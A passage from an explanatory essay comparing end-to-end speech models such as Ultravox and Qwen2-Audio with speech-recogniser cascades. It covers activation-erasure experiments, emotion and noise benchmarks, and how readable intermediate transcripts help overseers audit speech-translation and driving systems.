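The speech model Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matched cascade. When they sorted news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, usually after transcribing the story correctly. On common-sense questions, they sometimes misrecognized the same word. For example, both took "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Qwen2-Audio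 was less like its cascade, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be solved from the words alone.

Billa then decoded the activations of Ultravox's last layer into words, about a third of which appeared in the true transcript. He gave the decoded text to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model, which agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (0.94) but hardly at all on whether a review was positive (0.14). A few keywords are enough to identify a sports story, but losing a "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. This decoded text would give an overseer a much worse record than Whisper's transcript would.

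He also erased selected information from the activations. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy.

| What he erased | News topics | Positive or negative review | Speaker's emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% |
| Directions that predict the words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
| Pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% |

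Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation. The shared mistakes support this better than the zeros, which are too low to be straightforward evidence. Reviews have only two possible labels, so a model that had lost only the transcript should still guess right about half the time. He applied the erasure throughout the run, including while the model wrote its answer, so it probably also damaged the model's ability to use text at all.

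The last row bears on the usual argument for direct models, that they can detect how somebody speaks. Information about pitch and loudness was still present in the final layers, but removing it lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3 points. Qwen2-Audio lost 18 points, so it seems to use this information more. The strongest cascade, which had no access to tone of voice, scored 51.8 percent on emotion, compared with 39.8 for Ultravox and 51.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A direct model clearly beat the cascade only on sarcasm, where Gemini scored 68.1 percent and the cascade 60.0.

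The cascade also handled background chatter better. On short reviews, Gemini led by 2 points in quiet conditions but trailed by 5.6 points when the chatter was as loud as the speaker. The cascade benefited from Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, without its language model having to process noisy audio.

All of these models are now old. Billa examined the internals of only two, and the tasks that can be solved from the words alone used synthetic speech. Still, if a direct model mostly works from a poor internal transcript, a developer loses little on such tasks by using a speech recogniser to produce a good one.

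### What keeps a transcript or an object list in use

Errors in subtitles rarely injure anyone, so few users of speech translation ask for the kind of proof that a driverless car needs. Speech translation systems have kept the intermediate transcript mainly because the transcription and translation stages can each learn from their own data. Recordings with transcripts and texts with translations are plentiful, while recordings paired with translations are scarcer. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes an IWSLT entry from Karlsruhe that filled this gap by transcribing English speech and translating the text into German, Italian and Chinese.

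Readable stages can therefore move out of the product and into the preparation of its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe this shift in driving. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those examples before its network could imitate people. The rule about stopping would be a line of code in a pipeline car, but in an end-to-end system it becomes a decision about which recordings to delete, and they suspect that mistakes there are harder to find. To understand such a car, an overseer would need the data-preparation code as well as the car's logs.

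Transcripts preserve tone of voice worst of all, and the usual contests barely test it. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* ranks systems by how closely their written output matches a written reference translation, with human evaluation as a supplement. A system may lose no points for translating a sarcastic "great" literally. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, asked instead whether spoken translations preserved what the speaker was trying to do. The best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a 5-point scale. If users start to demand this, cascades will have to pass information about tone, as well as words, from one model to the next.

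A developer could add labels to the transcript, such as "sarcastic" or "stress on the second word", and the handover would stay readable. But someone would have to decide in advance which labels a listener needs, the same problem Elluswamy described with the chickens and the geese. Waymo's approach of passing on the full representation would also work here, with the translator receiving the full audio representation and the transcript kept beside it for checking. The speaker could still catch a misheard word, but could no longer be sure that the translation came from the words on the screen.
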